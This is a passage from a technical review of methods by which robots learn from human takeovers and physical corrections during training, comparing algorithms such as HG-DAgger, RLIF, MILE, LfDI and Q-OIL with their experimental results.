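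The training is ordinary imitation. The data includes only the steps the human controlled, plus the whole of any run the robot completes without help. The overseer holds a button on a virtual-reality controller to take over and releases it to hand control back. A heat map on the camera image shows where the grippers spent time in the original demonstrations, so the overseer can see where to take the robot during a recovery.

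#### How performance scaled with data

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on a simulated assembly task and three real tasks for a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a burger into a takeaway box. On the shirt task, the policy reached 78.3% success after 5 hours of data. On similar tasks, two earlier systems had reached 75% with about 89 hours and about 64% with 116 hours. Those systems used other robots and policies, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much data RaC saves. With the robot and policy held fixed, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations of shirt hanging. It also consistently beat HG-DAgger.

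The researchers studied the two rules separately in simulation. Without the first rule, overseers rarely went back, so the data contained 3 to 10 frames of correction for each frame of recovery, compared with 1 to 2 under RaC. To test the second rule, they dropped the first and compared ending the episode after a takeover with letting it continue. Ending it gave better results as the data grew.

Policies from later rounds made more recoveries in their successful runs, and their success rates rose roughly with the number of recoveries. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they spend longer on a problem. But the later policies had also trained on more data of every kind, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the improvement came from retrying.

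#### Why continuing can contaminate the data

Hu and colleagues' reason for ending the episode is that later takeovers may not prepare the robot for the situations it reaches on its own. Suppose the overseer rescues the yoghurt cup and sets it neatly in a corner of the box. If the run continues, the robot packs the fruit beside a cup that a person placed, and any takeover during the fruit subtask teaches it what to do in that situation. When the robot works alone, it may tend to leave the cup leaning towards the middle, so packing the fruit would be a different problem from the one the overseer demonstrated.

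When an episode continues after a takeover, the later data come from states that the robot and the overseer produced together, and collecting them takes up some of the overseer's limited time. If the episode ends instead, the overseer can spend that time on the early subtasks. Once the robot can do those alone, takeovers in the later subtasks will cover the states it reaches by itself.

The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence for it comes from one simulated task. Ending the run also means that someone has to reset the scene after every takeover. A robot doing a real job can't leave a box half packed, so the rule suits training sessions better than deployment.

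### When to hand control back

Tang and Zhi's system, AutoIntervene, automatically switches control from the robot to the operator and back. It stores the images and actions from all the data that trained the policy. While the robot is in control, the system looks for stored moments that resemble both the current camera images and the actions the policy proposes. If two checks in a row find no good match, the operator takes over. The policy keeps proposing actions in the background, and it regains control when two proposals in a row match stored moments.

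Under robot control, the search covers only the part of the memory from the current phase of the task, because similar images can require different actions at different times. During a takeover, it covers the whole memory, since the operator may have completed part of the task.

Tang and Zhi compared automatic and manual switching on seven real tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a box. Each task started with 30 training demonstrations. In both takeover conditions, they ran two rounds of training and kept the human steps from five successful runs per task in each round.

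| Training data | Mean success | Extra human control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| Plus ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Plus manual takeovers | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Plus automatic takeovers | 80.0% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi report a mean gain of 49.1 percentage points, which is the difference between the first row and the last. It measures the combined effect of two rounds of takeovers and retraining. Automatic switching outperformed manual switching by 11.4 points. It did better on five tasks, and manual switching did better on the other two by one run out of 25.

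Tang and Zhi attribute the advantage to the way manual takeovers end. A person has to notice that the robot has recovered and then press a button, so the takeover often includes extra steps at the end that the robot could have done itself. New data make up a fixed third of the training examples, so if 40 of a takeover's 100 steps are extra, the useful 60 make up only 20% of the examples instead of 33%.

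The results for one task fit this explanation less well. When the robot packed a towel into a box, automatic switching used more operator time than manual switching (112 seconds against 83) but led to a higher success rate (84% against 60%). The two conditions also differed in when the takeovers began, and the experiment didn't vary the start and end separately.

Together with ThriftyDAgger, where the longer takeovers were associated with better results, this suggests that no single takeover length is best. A takeover should probably last until the robot can continue alone, which might take 5 steps after a slip and 50 after a jam. Takeovers should get shorter as the policy improves. If the robot is also bad at the subtask itself, it may be worth having the person finish the subtask, as RaC does.

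It can be hard for software to tell when the robot is ready to take back control. In another test, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 cm so that the robot's grasp failed. AutoIntervene called the operator and returned control correctly in all ten runs. Their adapted version of LazyDAgger, an earlier method by Hoque and colleagues that measures disagreement between robot and operator, never returned control because the two kept disagreeing throughout the recovery. ThriftyDAgger's return rule uses the same kind of disagreement, so it could have the same problem.

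### How much the human steps count

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does itself, whereas Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), keeps most of it. Sirius is for robots already at work, with an operator who steps in whenever necessary so that every job succeeds. Most of the robot's own steps are therefore worth copying, but there are so many of them that they could outweigh the takeovers in training.

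Sirius therefore gives each kind of step its own weight. If P(c) is the share of kind c in the data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training, each step of that kind gets the weight P*(c)/P(c). The policy then learns by behaviour cloning, with each step's contribution multiplied by its weight. Here is how this works for an invented dataset:

| Kind of step | Share of data | Share of training | Weight |
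|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 8% | 50% | 6.25 |
| The robot's last 15 steps before each takeover | 7% | 0% | 0 |
| All other robot steps | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

Takeovers always get half of the training weight, and demonstrations keep their actual share of the data. The steps just before a takeover get no weight, because the operator's decision to step in suggests that they were bad. The robot's other steps get the remaining weight.

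On two simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues found that performance was best when takeovers made up half of the training. They suggest that a smaller share wastes the most useful data and a larger one leaves too little variety. Removing the special treatment of any of the first three kinds of step made the policy worse. They also limited the memory to 500 runs, discarding those with the least human control first. The resulting policies were at least as good as those trained on everything, which in one task was more than 3,000 runs. A single operator supplied all the takeovers for each task, so the best weights might differ for someone with other habits.

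As the policies improved, the operator's share of the steps fell. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures automatically and rewinds the robot. The operator's share fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but ARMADA's share could fall further because the rewinding meant it started higher.

#### Takeovers in a reinforcement learner's memory

A policy that imitates takeovers will be about as slow and clumsy as the person who performed them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses takeovers as experience for reinforcement learning. Its system, HIL-SERL, gives a reward only when an image classifier detects that the task is complete. The system learns to estimate the value of actions, so it can come to choose a better action than the person took.

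HIL-SERL stores experience in two memories. The first starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the second holds what happens during training. Takeover steps go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its data from each memory, so at least half of every batch is human behaviour, even if the robot has taken 50,000 steps and the overseer only 2,000.

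HIL-SERL reached 100% success on a set of tasks that included inserting computer parts and assembling furniture, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Behaviour cloning averaged 49.7%, and its successful attempts took nearly twice as long. Both methods had the same amount of human data, so the comparison shows the benefit of reinforcement learning more than that of takeovers. In one task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, HIL-SERL used demonstrations and no live takeovers.

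If the overseer always takes over after a bad grip and finishes the job, this kind of learner may overestimate the value of the bad grip, because it keeps leading to a reward. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. In their experience, the policy improves faster when the overseer makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore.

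*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses short and long takeovers for different purposes. Both help the learner identify a range of reasonable actions, but only takeovers that continue until the task succeeds are added to the demonstrations as examples for learning the value of success. On five real tasks, ReF-HIL succeeded in 92% to 100% of trials, while HG-DAgger ranged from 5% to 87% and HIL-SERL never exceeded 17%. HIL-SERL may have needed more time, since its original experiments ran for one to six hours, whereas ReF-HIL reached 90% success on every task in about an hour or less. Still, imitating takeovers can evidently outperform reinforcement learning when training is short.

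### Handing the takeovers to a learned agent

In HIL-SERL the operator may have to steer for about half of the training. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, add a second learning agent that does most of this work. It repeatedly chooses which of three controllers should run next:

- the policy that is learning the task
- a controller that steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration
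- a program that combines basic movements, such as opening the gripper, using estimates of where the objects are.

The agent's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each use of the second or third controller and for long stretches of control, so it learns when and how to intervene and when to stop. Steps taken by these two controllers go into both of HIL-SERL's replay buffers, just as human takeovers do. A person can still step in for safety.

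If the helpers work well from the start, the agent might always choose them, and the policy would get no practice. The system therefore makes the policy run alone at regular intervals and measures its progress along the demonstrated path. After several good results in a row, these test periods get longer. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate when running alone rose from 0% to 88%.

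Over five tasks, the final policies averaged 89.7% success, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL. The human controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% in HIL-SERL. But the policy needed about as much help as it did there, since the software helpers and the human together controlled 56% of the steps.

When Lin and colleagues removed the program of basic movements, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Removing the controller that follows the demonstration cut success to about 50%. Much of the human work has therefore moved to before training, when someone writes the program and records the demonstrations. This works for tasks that people can describe using object positions and simple movements, but for other tasks the robot will probably still need a person who can take over.

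## What the timing of a takeover tells the learner

A takeover corrects the learner, and its timing also shows how the overseer judged the learner's moves. An overseer who takes control at move 47 of the lunch-box run has judged that something before that move was unacceptable. By not stepping in sooner, the overseer has also implied that the earlier moves were good enough.

HG-DAgger doesn't use either judgement. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of what can go wrong. An agent can turn left or right at a junction. Turning left leads to a state the overseer won't accept, so the overseer takes over and shows it the way out. An agent that always turns left and then copies the rescue perfectly makes no errors on the human data, so HG-DAgger doesn't change its behaviour, although the overseer has to step in on every run. In the same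 way, a lunch-box robot could become very good at rescuing tipped cups but keep gripping them by the rim.

An algorithm that learns from the timing of a takeover needs a rule for how far back to assign blame. The recording of the lunch-box run shows that the takeover happened at move 47, but not that the mistake happened at move 38.

### A fixed window of bad steps

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method of Spencer and colleagues, assumes that the overseer regards some combinations of state and action as good enough. The overseer takes over as soon as the robot leaves this set and hands back control when the robot is inside it again. The algorithm then learns a cost Q(s, a), and the policy always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each kind of step puts a constraint on Q:

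- For the robot's steps well before a takeover, which were good enough, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- For the robot's last few steps before a takeover, which were bad, Q(s, a) > B.
- For the overseer's own steps, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

The threshold B can be any number, and Spencer and colleagues use 0. Training uses all the data collected so far and penalises each broken constraint in proportion to how badly Q breaks it. Q only has to put good and bad steps on the right sides of the threshold and rank the overseer's actions first. Unlike an ordinary value function, it doesn't have to predict future rewards.

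Like DAgger, the algorithm has a guarantee that covers the states the robot itself reaches. If some policy satisfies the constraints well on all the collected data, the best policy from training will do nearly as well in its own runs. The guarantee still holds if the algorithm uses only the moment of the takeover and none of the overseer's actions, so an emergency stop button would be enough.

The designer has to choose the length of the bad window. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps because their robot, a small car, planned 15 steps ahead. In the lunch-box run, 15 steps would cover moves 32 to 46, which include the bad grip and six harmless moves before it. A window of 5 steps would cover only moves 42 to 46, and the rim grip would count as good enough. Data from other runs can correct some of these errors. For example, the robot makes the same reaching movements in many runs without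 a takeover, so those movements will also get many good labels.

In a test with a human overseer, the car had to learn to take a sharp corner. EIL needed 311 steps of human control before the car consistently avoided collisions, and HG-DAgger needed 223. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, whereas EIL had also learned that the smooth driving between recoveries was acceptable.

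In simulation, with a program as the overseer, EIL needed less expert data than HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily this overseer stepped in and found an intermediate level worked best. A very strict overseer prevented mistakes that would have produced useful data, and a very lax one gave too little feedback. In a racing game where the simulated overseer judged similar states inconsistently, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

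### A penalty that spreads backwards

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) avoids choosing a window. Its method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, with no reward for the task itself. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which earlier actions tend to lead to takeovers.

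In the lunch-box run, move 46 gets the −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rim grip eight moves earlier gets a value of about −0.99⁸, or −0.92, if it always leads to a takeover. A grip around the body of the cup has a value near 0 if the robot usually finishes without help after it, so the robot learns to prefer that grip. It needs enough runs with both kinds of grip to learn this preference. Moves 39 to 45 also get low values, but if the cup will tip whatever the robot does, every alternative to those moves gets a low value too, so the robot doesn't learn to change them.

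RLIF assumes that the overseer is more likely to step in when the robot's action is bad, but not that the overseer then acts well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, whereas one that learns to avoid takeovers stays out of such situations.

Most of the experiments used simulated overseers with separate levels of skill and judgement. The overseer's skill determined the actions it took. Its judgement was a value function Q_ref, and it took over with high probability, such as 95%, whenever

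Q_ref(s, overseer's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ,

where δ is the size of mistake it tolerates. On the simulated Hopper, an overseer with good judgement could score only about 15 on a scale where an expert scores 100. RLIF reached 108 with this overseer, and HG-DAgger reached 25. When the overseer stepped in at random times, RLIF's average fell to 75 and its results varied widely.

Good judgement mattered more than skill. Luo and colleagues varied both on the simulated Walker, with these scores for RLIF:

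| Overseer's skill | Poor judgement | Medium judgement | Good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| About 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

The theory fits this pattern. RLIF falls short of the best policy by at most an error term plus the smaller of two shortfalls: that of the overseer's own policy and that of the policy behind the overseer's judgement. The corresponding bound for DAgger includes only the first of these shortfalls. But the RLIF proof assumes that the overseer would not object to either policy, so it doesn't cover overseers who step in for unrelated reasons.

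With a human overseer, a real robot arm took about 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg using camera images, and it then succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

### Learning from silence

In RLIF, a step without a takeover gets a reward of 0 whether the overseer liked it or barely tolerated it. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık try to learn more from these steps by modelling how the overseer decides whether to intervene. That decision depends on what the overseer expects the robot to do, how bad that would be and how much trouble it is to intervene. For example, an overseer is more likely to take over if they expect the robot to hit a glass jar than a plastic one.

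In model-based intervention learning (MILE), the probability of a takeover in state s is

Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c).

Here a_h is the action the overseer would take, a_r is the action they expect from the robot, and c is the cost of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If c = 1 and the overseer's action is better by 0.2, the probability of a takeover is Φ(−0.8), or about 21%. If it is better by 3, the probability is about 98%. If a clumsier interface raises c to 3, a gap of 3 leads to a takeover only half the time, and the robot learns less when the overseer doesn't intervene.

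MILE can be trained without access to Q because it assumes that the overseer picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The difference in Q between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities, so training needs only two networks: the robot's policy, which stands in for the overseer's, and a model of what the overseer expects from the robot. After a takeover, training moves the policy away from the expected behaviour and towards the overseer's action. When the overseer doesn't intervene, it moves the policy closer to the expected behaviour, because a large gap between them would have made a takeover likely.

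MILE matched or beat the other methods on four simulated tasks, but the simulated overseers decided when to step in by the same formula that MILE fits, which gave it an advantage. The tests with people were smaller but more convincing. With a human overseer, a real robot trained with MILE learned to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. It reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods it was compared with improved little. In a study with ten participants, MILE predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained directly to classify them.

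MILE's intervention model uses only the current state, though Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. In the lunch-box run, the overseer says nothing at move 38 because nothing looks wrong yet. MILE would treat this silence as evidence that the robot's expected behaviour in that state was acceptable.

### When the overseer is late

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies late takeovers. An overseer may step in late because they are distracted, don't notice an error until it has grown, or trust the robot to recover. The robot then learns less from the takeover. For example, if a robot is drifting off its path and the overseer steps in just before it hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid trees at the last moment, but it may not learn how to stay on the path.

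Their model assumes that every step has a cost c(s, a) in the overseer's mind, and that the overseer takes over at step t if the total over a recent window of w steps exceeds a threshold α:

c(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c(s_t, a_t) > α.

A higher α means a longer delay before the overseer reacts. Suppose the rim grip at move 38 has a cost of 1, moves 39 to 43 have no cost, and moves 44, 45 and 46 each have a cost of 1 as the cup tips. An overseer with α = 0.5 would react at move 38, one with α = 1 at move 44 and one with α = 3 at move 46. The window has to include move 38 for the grip to count.

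The algorithm, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), has to estimate these costs, which it isn't given. It compares a segment that ended in a takeover with one that didn't, possibly from a different run. If the overseer's threshold was at least as high in the first segment as in the second, the first must have had the higher cost, because its cost exceeded its threshold while the second segment's cost did not.

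Without that condition, the comparison could be wrong, because the absence of a takeover is weaker evidence of good behavior when the overseer is less attentive. If an attentive overseer steps in over a slight wobble and a distracted one lets a serious error pass, the segment without a takeover may be the worse one.

The probability that segment i cost more than segment j is

exp(C_i) / (exp(C_i) + exp(C_j)),

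where C_i and C_j are the learned costs summed over each segment. In the lunch-box task, both kinds of segment will contain the same reaching and lifting movements. Rim grips will appear much more often in the segments that end in takeovers, so the algorithm can learn to assign them a high cost. The robot then learns to copy the overseer's actions and to choose low-cost actions in all states, including those where nobody took over.

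LfDI requires a value for α, so after each takeover the overseer rates the delay on a four-point scale. A rating of 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, 2 means it would have crashed within 10 steps or had made some other significant mistake, 3 means it needed help immediately, and 4 means the takeover came too late. People can judge four rough levels more easily than an exact number of steps.

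#### What delay costs, and how much the labels recover

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delayed takeovers by training HG-DAgger on three equal-sized datasets from a simulated humanoid overseen by a program. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. On a dataset with long delays, LfDI reached 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger.

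The gains were larger on a simulated highway with human overseers. LfDI's car travelled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger, and 34% of its runs ended in a crash or serious driving error, compared with 85%. LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised, but without them its car still travelled 833 units. Less accurate delay ratings reduced the distance to 706. On a roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs and HG-DAgger completed 61%. At an intersection, the two completed about the same share, and LfDI crashed slightly less often.

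EIL's car travelled only 130 units on the highway, and every run ended in a crash or serious driving error. With late takeovers, many of the steps that EIL treats as good enough cause the trouble. Longer windows didn't solve the problem because they mixed good and bad steps.

Some of the delay in these experiments was deliberate, since Zhu and colleagues asked the overseers to tolerate larger errors as the car improved. But people often intervene late without being asked to. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 participants who supervised a robot arm placing blocks in holes. Many participants waited until the movement was nearly over. A model based on several features of the robot's movement up to that point predicted the timing of corrections better than one based only on the path's efficiency.

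In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues found that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. Zhu and colleagues instead expect people to wait longer, because they trust the robot more. An algorithm therefore can't safely infer the overseer's delay from the robot's competence, which is a reason to ask the overseer.

#### Early takeovers

If the overseer steps in before anything has gone wrong, the robot never reaches the dangerous states and collects no data there. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address this by applying the overseer's preference to predicted future states. Their system predicts where the robot would go if it kept repeating its current action and shows the overseer this path. If the overseer takes over, the algorithm assumes that the overseer would also prefer their own action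 to the robot's in each of the next L predicted states.

A larger L covers more of the dangerous states, but the overseer's action is less likely to be the right one there. In a driving simulator, performance was best at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds. With a human overseer and 10,000 steps of training, the policy completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods and 1% for EIL.

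### When people step in, and how well they act

EIL, RLIF and MILE each make assumptions about the overseer that their designers mostly tested on simulated overseers. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against human data. In the pilot study, eight people experienced in remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled about 40,000. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function to judge the robot's and the humans' actions.

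The quality of the robot's latest action was a poor predictor of whether a person would take over. Compared with the best available action, it was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Progress was a better predictor, since the value of the state had usually levelled off or fallen over the steps before a takeover. This was true for every participant and task.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model in which a takeover becomes likely if the value has changed by less than a threshold over the last k steps. The best fit was k = 9 with a threshold of −0.158, which means a fall of more than 0.158 over nine steps, on a scale where completing the task is worth 1. The fitted model therefore responds more to a drop in value than to a pause in progress. On new data it identified 61% of the steps where people intervened, but only 18% of the steps it flagged were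 correct. The corresponding figures for a model based on the latest action were 45% and 11%. Progress evidently affects when people step in, but most of the variation in timing remains unexplained.

The human actions were often poor. The researchers estimated how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal after each action, and divided this by the number it would need after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for full demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. The reference value function may be unreliable for actions that the reference policy rarely takes, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Even so, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

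People's actions also differed from those of the robot's final policy, and the policy's actions had higher estimated values in the same states. People and final policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to strategy. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot learns to grasp it from the right, so copying every takeover could mix the two strategies.

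### A bonus that must not spread

Q-OIL (Q-optimistic intervention learning) therefore treats takeovers as suggestions about what to explore. It is a reinforcement learning method that rewards completing the task and adds a small bonus b to every step the overseer controls. The policy also imitates these steps, but with a low weight.

The bonus could easily lead the robot to favor mistakes that require a rescue. Suppose the lunch-box robot learns with a single critic, a network that estimates the value of actions, and b = 0.025. The overseer's moves 47 to 50 each earn the bonus. Once the robot has learned to perform the rescue itself, the critic's estimates include these bonuses whenever the cup tips, and training carries them back to the moves that led there. With a discount factor of 0.99, they add about 0.09 to the value of the rim grip at move 38. A good grip leads to no rescue and earns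 no bonus, so the robot could come to prefer the rim grip.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn to match these targets:

Task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The bonus b is zero on the robot's own steps. Both critics use the task critic's estimate of future value, and the task critic never receives a bonus. The optimistic critic therefore adds value to the overseer's moves 47 to 50 but not to move 46 or the grip at move 38. The policy learns from the optimistic critic.

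As the robot improves and people intervene less, steps with a bonus make up a smaller share of its memory, so they have less influence. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew. In a small grid world, the bonus spread to all the states the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

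Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL achieved the highest success rates with the fewest interventions. On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%, compared with 0% and 30% for the same method without the bonus and second critic. The coffee figures come from only ten trials per method.

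#### Why a penalty and a bonus can both make sense

RLIF penalizes the robot's last move before a takeover, while Q-OIL rewards the overseer's moves during it. In the lunch-box run, the penalty goes to move 46 and the bonus goes to moves 47 to 50. The penalty has to spread to earlier moves because the mistake usually happened before the penalized move, but the bonus must not, because it would then reward the moves that led to the trouble.

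The methods also suit different situations. RLIF has no task reward, so takeovers are its only evidence that something went wrong. Q-OIL can rely on the task reward to signal mistakes and use takeovers to find promising actions sooner. A penalty for takeovers could still add useful information when frequent rescues make the task reward misleading, as they can in HIL-SERL. A learner could use both the penalty and the bonus, as long as the bonus didn't cancel out the penalty. These differences don't settle whether agents trained in these ways learn to avoid overrides or to rely on them.

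In the test with four people, RLIF failed to learn either task within 8,000 to 12,000 steps, although it had done well with a human overseer in its original experiments. This is possibly because people react to poor progress over several steps, so the −1 reward is often assigned to an action that was no worse than usual. Reinforcement learning can still identify the actions responsible, but it may need more runs.

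### How far to trust simulated overseers

Teegavarapu and colleagues also ranked the six methods under different simulated overseers. HIL-SERL did better when the overseer stepped in at random, and HG-DAgger did better when the overseer reacted to single bad actions. Only the overseer that reacted to poor progress produced the same ranking as the four people. It therefore matters who supplied the takeovers in each study:

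| Method | Simulated overseers | Human overseers |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | Simulated car, racing game | Small real car |
| RLIF | Walking, hopping and hand tasks | Peg insertion, cloth unfolding |
| MILE | Lunar lander, three robot-arm tasks | Block insertion, ten-person study |
| LfDI | Humanoid | Three driving simulations |
| Predictive preference learning | Driving, two robot-arm tasks | Driving simulation |
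| Q-OIL | Three robot-arm tasks, tests of the bonus | Pilot study, two simulated and five real tasks |

The simulated overseers for RLIF and MILE decided whether to step in by comparing single actions, a rule that the pilot data contradict. The two methods' large advantages in simulation are therefore weaker evidence than their smaller tests with people. The match between Q-OIL's simulated overseer and human supervision is also provisional, because it rests on one ranking of six methods from two tasks.

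## Physical corrections when human and robot share control

During a takeover, the robot's own commands have no effect, but in shared control they act together with the human's input. For example, a person can push a robot's arm while its motors are still running, and the arm responds to both forces, so an intervention can be as short as a nudge.

A push shows which way the person wants the arm to move at one moment, but not how to complete the movement. The designer has to decide how much of the robot's behaviour the push should change.

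### Three ways to interpret a push

Suppose the lunch-box robot carries the yoghurt cup 40 cm above the table. The overseer worries that the cup will fall and burst, so they push the arm down. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, compare three ways for the robot to respond:

- *As to a disturbance.* The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path as if a spring were pulling it back. This is impedance control, the usual response in robotics. The overseer has to keep pushing until the cup is in the box.
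- *As to a correction of the current motion.* The robot bends its planned path around the push, so the cup also travels lower just before and after that point.
- *As to evidence about the objective.* The robot infers that it should stay close to the table and replans the whole movement.

In a simulation, a robot carried coffee over a laptop, and a simulated person guided it back whenever it strayed too far from the path they wanted. When the robot learned about the objective, it avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. When it only bent its path, the person had to make more corrections and use more force.

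The choice matters even more for late pushes. Wang and colleagues found that people may make their first correction at any stage of a robot's movement. A push near the end can't improve much of the current motion, but the robot can still learn from it for the next attempt.

### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), introduced the method for learning about the objective. It assumes that the reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of features, R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ). Here Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory, such as closeness to the table, and θ contains the weights. The robot knows the features but not the right weights. When someone pushes it, it takes four steps:

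1. It bends its planned trajectory ξ_r into the one the person seems to want, ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h. U_h is the force of the push at that moment and zero at all other times, μ sets the size of the bend, and A spreads it over neighbouring points while keeping both ends fixed.
2. It calculates the features of both trajectories.
3. It updates the weights: θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)), where α is the learning rate.
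4. It plans the best trajectory for the new weights and follows it, still giving way to further pushes.

Suppose the planned path has five points, all 40 cm above the table, and the overseer pushes the middle one down by 20 cm. If A penalises differences between neighbouring points, the heights become 40, 30, 20, 30 and 40 cm. Let closeness to the table be 1 − height/50 at each point. Closeness then totals 1.0 for the planned path and 1.8 for the bent one, so with α = 0.5 the weight on closeness rises by 0.4. The robot then plans a lower path for the rest of the movement, and would also stay low over a second table if it had to pass over one. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when the robot should apply such weights to a new task, such as packing the fruit.

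The update rule follows from a model of the person, much like the general scheme of Jeon and colleagues. The robot assumes that people prefer trajectories with a high reward but also avoid large changes, because those take effort. With some approximations, the most probable weights are those that maximise

Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2α),

where the sum covers all pushes so far and θ₀ contains the initial weights. The first term favours weights that rate the person's trajectories above the robot's, and the second keeps the weights close to their initial values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule.

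Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. They had to teach it to keep the cup upright, carry it lower or avoid a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that treated pushes as disturbances. The researchers chose the objectives and showed participants the path they wanted.

Participants pushed the learning robot with significantly less force and for less of each 15-second run, and it did the tasks better than the other robot. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but didn't find it any more predictable. Each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot couldn't attribute a push to the wrong feature.

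### Pushes that change too much

A robot arm has many joints, so it is hard to push it in a way that changes only one thing. Suppose the downward push also tilts the yoghurt cup a little, and total uprightness falls from 5 to 4.8. With α = 0.5, the weight for uprightness falls by 0.1, and the robot becomes less careful about spills. The overseer has to notice this and correct it.

Losey and colleagues therefore tested a rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight for closeness still rises by 0.4, but the weight for uprightness stays the same. Later pushes can change other weights. In a simulation, a person who tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their body had to correct the robot at an average of 3.56 time steps with this rule, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every weight.

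Twelve people then compared the two rules on a real arm. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time made them more accurate. When only the height was wrong, that rule preserved the correct angle better but learned the height less accurately. This may be because the robot learned nothing about height from a push that changed the angle more than the height.

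In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction under the one-at-a-time rule, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. But the rule didn't significantly reduce how hard or how long they pushed. The researchers had explained both rules to participants, so some may have adapted their pushes to the rule.

Both rules fail if the push concerns something the robot has no feature for. If the overseer pushes the cup away from a hot stove and the robot has features only for height and angle, it will attribute the push to one of those. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes checking whether the person could have changed the known features just as much with an easier push. If so, they probably meant something else, and the robot should be less confident in its interpretation.

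A robot can also learn the adjustment directly. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) describes a small policy, trained only on human corrections, that adjusts the movements of an existing policy and predicts the contact forces the robot should sense. Nobody has to list the relevant features, but the robot also doesn't get an explicit objective that it could use to plan a different movement.

### Several pushes with one purpose

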